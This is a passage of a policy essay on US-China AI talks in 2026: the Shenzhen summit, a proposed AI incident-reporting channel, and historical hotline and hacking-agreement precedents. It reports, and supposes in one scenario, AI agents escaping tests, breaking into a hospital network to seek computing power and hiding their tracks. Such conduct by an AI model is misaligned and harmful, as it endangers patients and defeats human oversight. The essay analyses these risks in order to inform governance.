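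Running the AI talks through the trade mechanism helps because its officials meet often and both presidents listen to them. But it puts AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs, rare earths and chips, so a quarrel over any of those could stop the AI talks. It also makes it easier for Beijing to ask for chips in exchange for cooperation, which is roughly what spoiled the Geneva meeting.

### Shenzhen and the November round

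Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

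Bessent said of the agreement that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he also said it concerned "major" operations. The first description would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to hit, while the second might allow a general to approve a campaign and leave machines to fight it. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

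China's published account doesn't confirm what Bessent said. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Volný notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi may well have agreed with Trump in private, since the idea fits what he says in public. But after Lima both governments described their agreement in much the same words, whereas the evidence for the broader promise from Shenzhen is an American official's television interview. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

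At a press conference on the same day, Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Until then he had opposed regulating AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He still spoke of a race, saying "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same event, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

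It is unclear whether the two governments held the round of talks they had promised for November. On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* then reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for November 27 and were settling the agenda and participants.

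In early December, however, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It cited the South China Morning Post, which noted that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Governments usually announce successful meetings, so the lack of an announcement is mildly discouraging, though officials may have met quietly or online.

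Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. That would be an obvious place for them to say what the guardrails are. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress would probably have to come from the two presidents' own meeting. Trade may take up most of that meeting. The two countries' trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Xi's team must "negotiate night and day" before Miami to prevent more export controls.

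### How the incident channel would handle a real accident

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an unreleased American model escapes from a test in California and breaks into a hospital's network in Chengdu. While looking for computing power, it locks the hospital's records, and surgeons have to cancel operations.

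The company would first have to notice the incident. If the agent hid its tracks, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face tried to do, the company might need days to work out what had happened. It would then have to tell the American government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. A California law passed in 2025 gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, but the reports go to a state emergency office that has no direct line to the Chinese government.

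China has a similar gap. In December, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, was still calling for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. But Chinese cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical systems to report serious incidents within an hour. Chinese officials would therefore probably hear from the hospital long before US officials heard from the company.

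Once American officials knew, they would have to decide whether the accident was serious enough to report, and the proposed thresholds differ. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent getting into a website or other internet resource in either country without permission. Chan would look for serious physical or economic harm. The American proposal before the September summit covered threats to national security. The Chengdu accident clearly meets the first two thresholds but perhaps not the third.

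If the Australian break-in had happened in China, it would probably have met only Triolo's test. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). With a high threshold, the warning would often come after the damage. A low threshold like Triolo's would bring some warnings before anyone was hurt, but it could overwhelm the people on duty with minor cases.

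Neither government has said publicly who would send the warning or who would receive it. Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff could do this from existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. An incident at a hospital would probably fall below that level, so engineers would talk first. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so both offices would need someone on duty at all hours.

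A useful warning would cover which model was involved, how to shut it out and whether copies were still running. American officials might hesitate to share some of this. For example, if the agent had used a software flaw that American spies also relied on, explaining the flaw would help China fix it. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even in tense periods, but that its survival will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

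The US and China have also not agreed on what should happen after a warning. Chinese engineers might want to question the company directly or see the model's logs. Beijing might demand that the company stop its tests, and the hospital might want compensation. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond.

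Once a channel exists, failing to use it can also raise suspicion. Suppose Chinese officials initially think that an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to call after 80% of accidents, and after 10% of attacks to disguise them as accidents. If Washington calls, the chance that the event was an attack falls to 11%. If it doesn't call, the chance rises to 82%, whereas without a channel it would have stayed at 50%. So if an American company hid an accident from its own government, Washington wouldn't call, and Beijing would be more suspicious than if the channel had never existed. That is a good reason to require companies to report such incidents before either government relies on the channel.

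### The Moscow hotline and China's silent ones

Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in August 1963, was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev.

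The two governments first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel was at war with its Arab neighbours, and exchanged about twenty messages. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian one. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. The Soviet leadership might otherwise have thought that America was joining the war. Nobody can show that the message prevented a clash, but it took almost no effort to send, and the AI channel is meant for the same kind of misunderstanding.

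The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked partly because both sides maintained it. Operators sent test messages every hour, so they would have quickly noticed a failure. The two governments did not agree on which accidents to report until 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. An AI incident is much harder to define than a nuclear explosion, and Washington and Beijing will probably have to revise their definition several times as AI changes.

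China's record with such lines is poor. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would talk to him. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained in 2021 that the military hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary.

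Beijing has also cut off contact as a punishment. It cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until the Woodside summit. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Chinese strategists have argued that crisis lines encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer. Chinese officers also can't say much to foreigners without political approval, which takes time.

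The AI channel might do better because it doesn't run through the armed forces. Beijing would also have a practical reason to answer in the Chengdu case, since the caller might know how to get the hospital working again. China would find it harder to make the call if a Chinese agent had shut down an American hospital. Somebody would have to report an embarrassing failure up the hierarchy, and then officials would have to admit it to a rival. Chinese officials hid the extent of the SARS epidemic in early 2003, which did great harm to their own country. An American company might also hide an AI accident for fear of lawsuits.

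### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

An agreement to stop doing something is harder to keep than an agreement to pass on warnings. In September 2015, Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. The United States had leverage because it had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in 2014 and was threatening sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

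Private companies could partly measure the results. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it believed to be Chinese. It counted 60 network break-ins by them in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, though the agreement may have sustained it. FireEye attributed the decline to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American pressure.

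The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The two countries were in a trade war by then, so China had less to lose by breaking its promise. The agreement probably helped for two or three years, which would be a long time in AI. But according to the Los Angeles Times, many in Washington remember it as a bargain that ended up hurting American companies, and that makes them warier of the next one.

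The comparison is more discouraging for joint guardrails than for the incident channel. Security companies could count break-ins because the victims were their customers, but outsiders have no comparable way to count dangerous experiments inside a Chinese or American laboratory. China's promise on military AI would be even harder to check, because a machine that chooses its own target can look the same from outside as one that waits for a person's approval.

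### How far the talks could go

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up, so both are reluctant to make concessions. Events since then mostly support him. Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing threatened to retaliate, and neither government has published details of how the channel would work. The main evidence against his view is Trump's announcement of guardrails, but so far there has been no more than the announcement.

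Other experts expect similar results but value them more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder it. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought later agreements could build on even a modest one. McGuire agrees that talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The other experts differ from him mainly over whether the September agreement is an early step or close to the limit of what talks can achieve.

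Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argues that the US-China talks should next address the steps developers must take before releasing an AI system. Bessent's November agenda includes a similar item, the testing of advanced models before release, but China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list it. Exchanging testing methods also wouldn't, by itself, require companies to use them.

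At a Hong Kong forum reported in early December, Chinese experts indicated which limits on AI might eventually be possible. Gao Wen, who directs a large government laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and rejected the slowdown that Amodei and Sam Altman have called for. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself would cover some of the same systems. If Trump and Xi ever define their guardrails, restrictions on these systems would be a promising subject, though Gao doesn't negotiate for China and nobody has a reliable test for whether a model can rewrite its goals.

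The Cold War gives some support to the view that contact can lead to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban treaty less than two months after agreeing on the hotline, but they didn't limit their missiles until 1972. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both countries, and by 1972 they could count each other's missile silos by satellite. The 2015 US-China hacking agreement also set up regular meetings between ministers, but these lapsed without leading to wider limits.

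Cui Fan, an economist at a university in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China could exchange warnings on those terms without losing ground in the competition, but they give it little reason to accept limits on its own AI. Given this record, the two governments could plausibly have a working channel for reporting AI incidents within the next year or so. They look unlikely to agree to limit development unless an accident frightens them both or they find much better ways to check on each other.

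Several developments would show that the dialogue was making real progress:

- The two governments publish the same definition of an incident that must be reported, as Gong Ke has urged.
- Each names an office that answers at any hour, and they test the line regularly.
- One of them reports an embarrassing accident of its own before the victims or journalists reveal it.
- The channel keeps working through a serious quarrel over trade or Taiwan.
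- Beijing publishes its own version of the understanding on military AI.
- The joint guardrails get negotiators, a deadline and at least one rule that would stop a company in each country from doing something it wants to do.

The first two would be easy, so their absence by mid-2027 would be a bad sign. A voluntary admission would be the most informative, because a government that only wanted good publicity would have no reason to make one. Friendly summits are much weaker evidence, since Trump and Xi held three in 2026 without saying who would take calls between the two governments.
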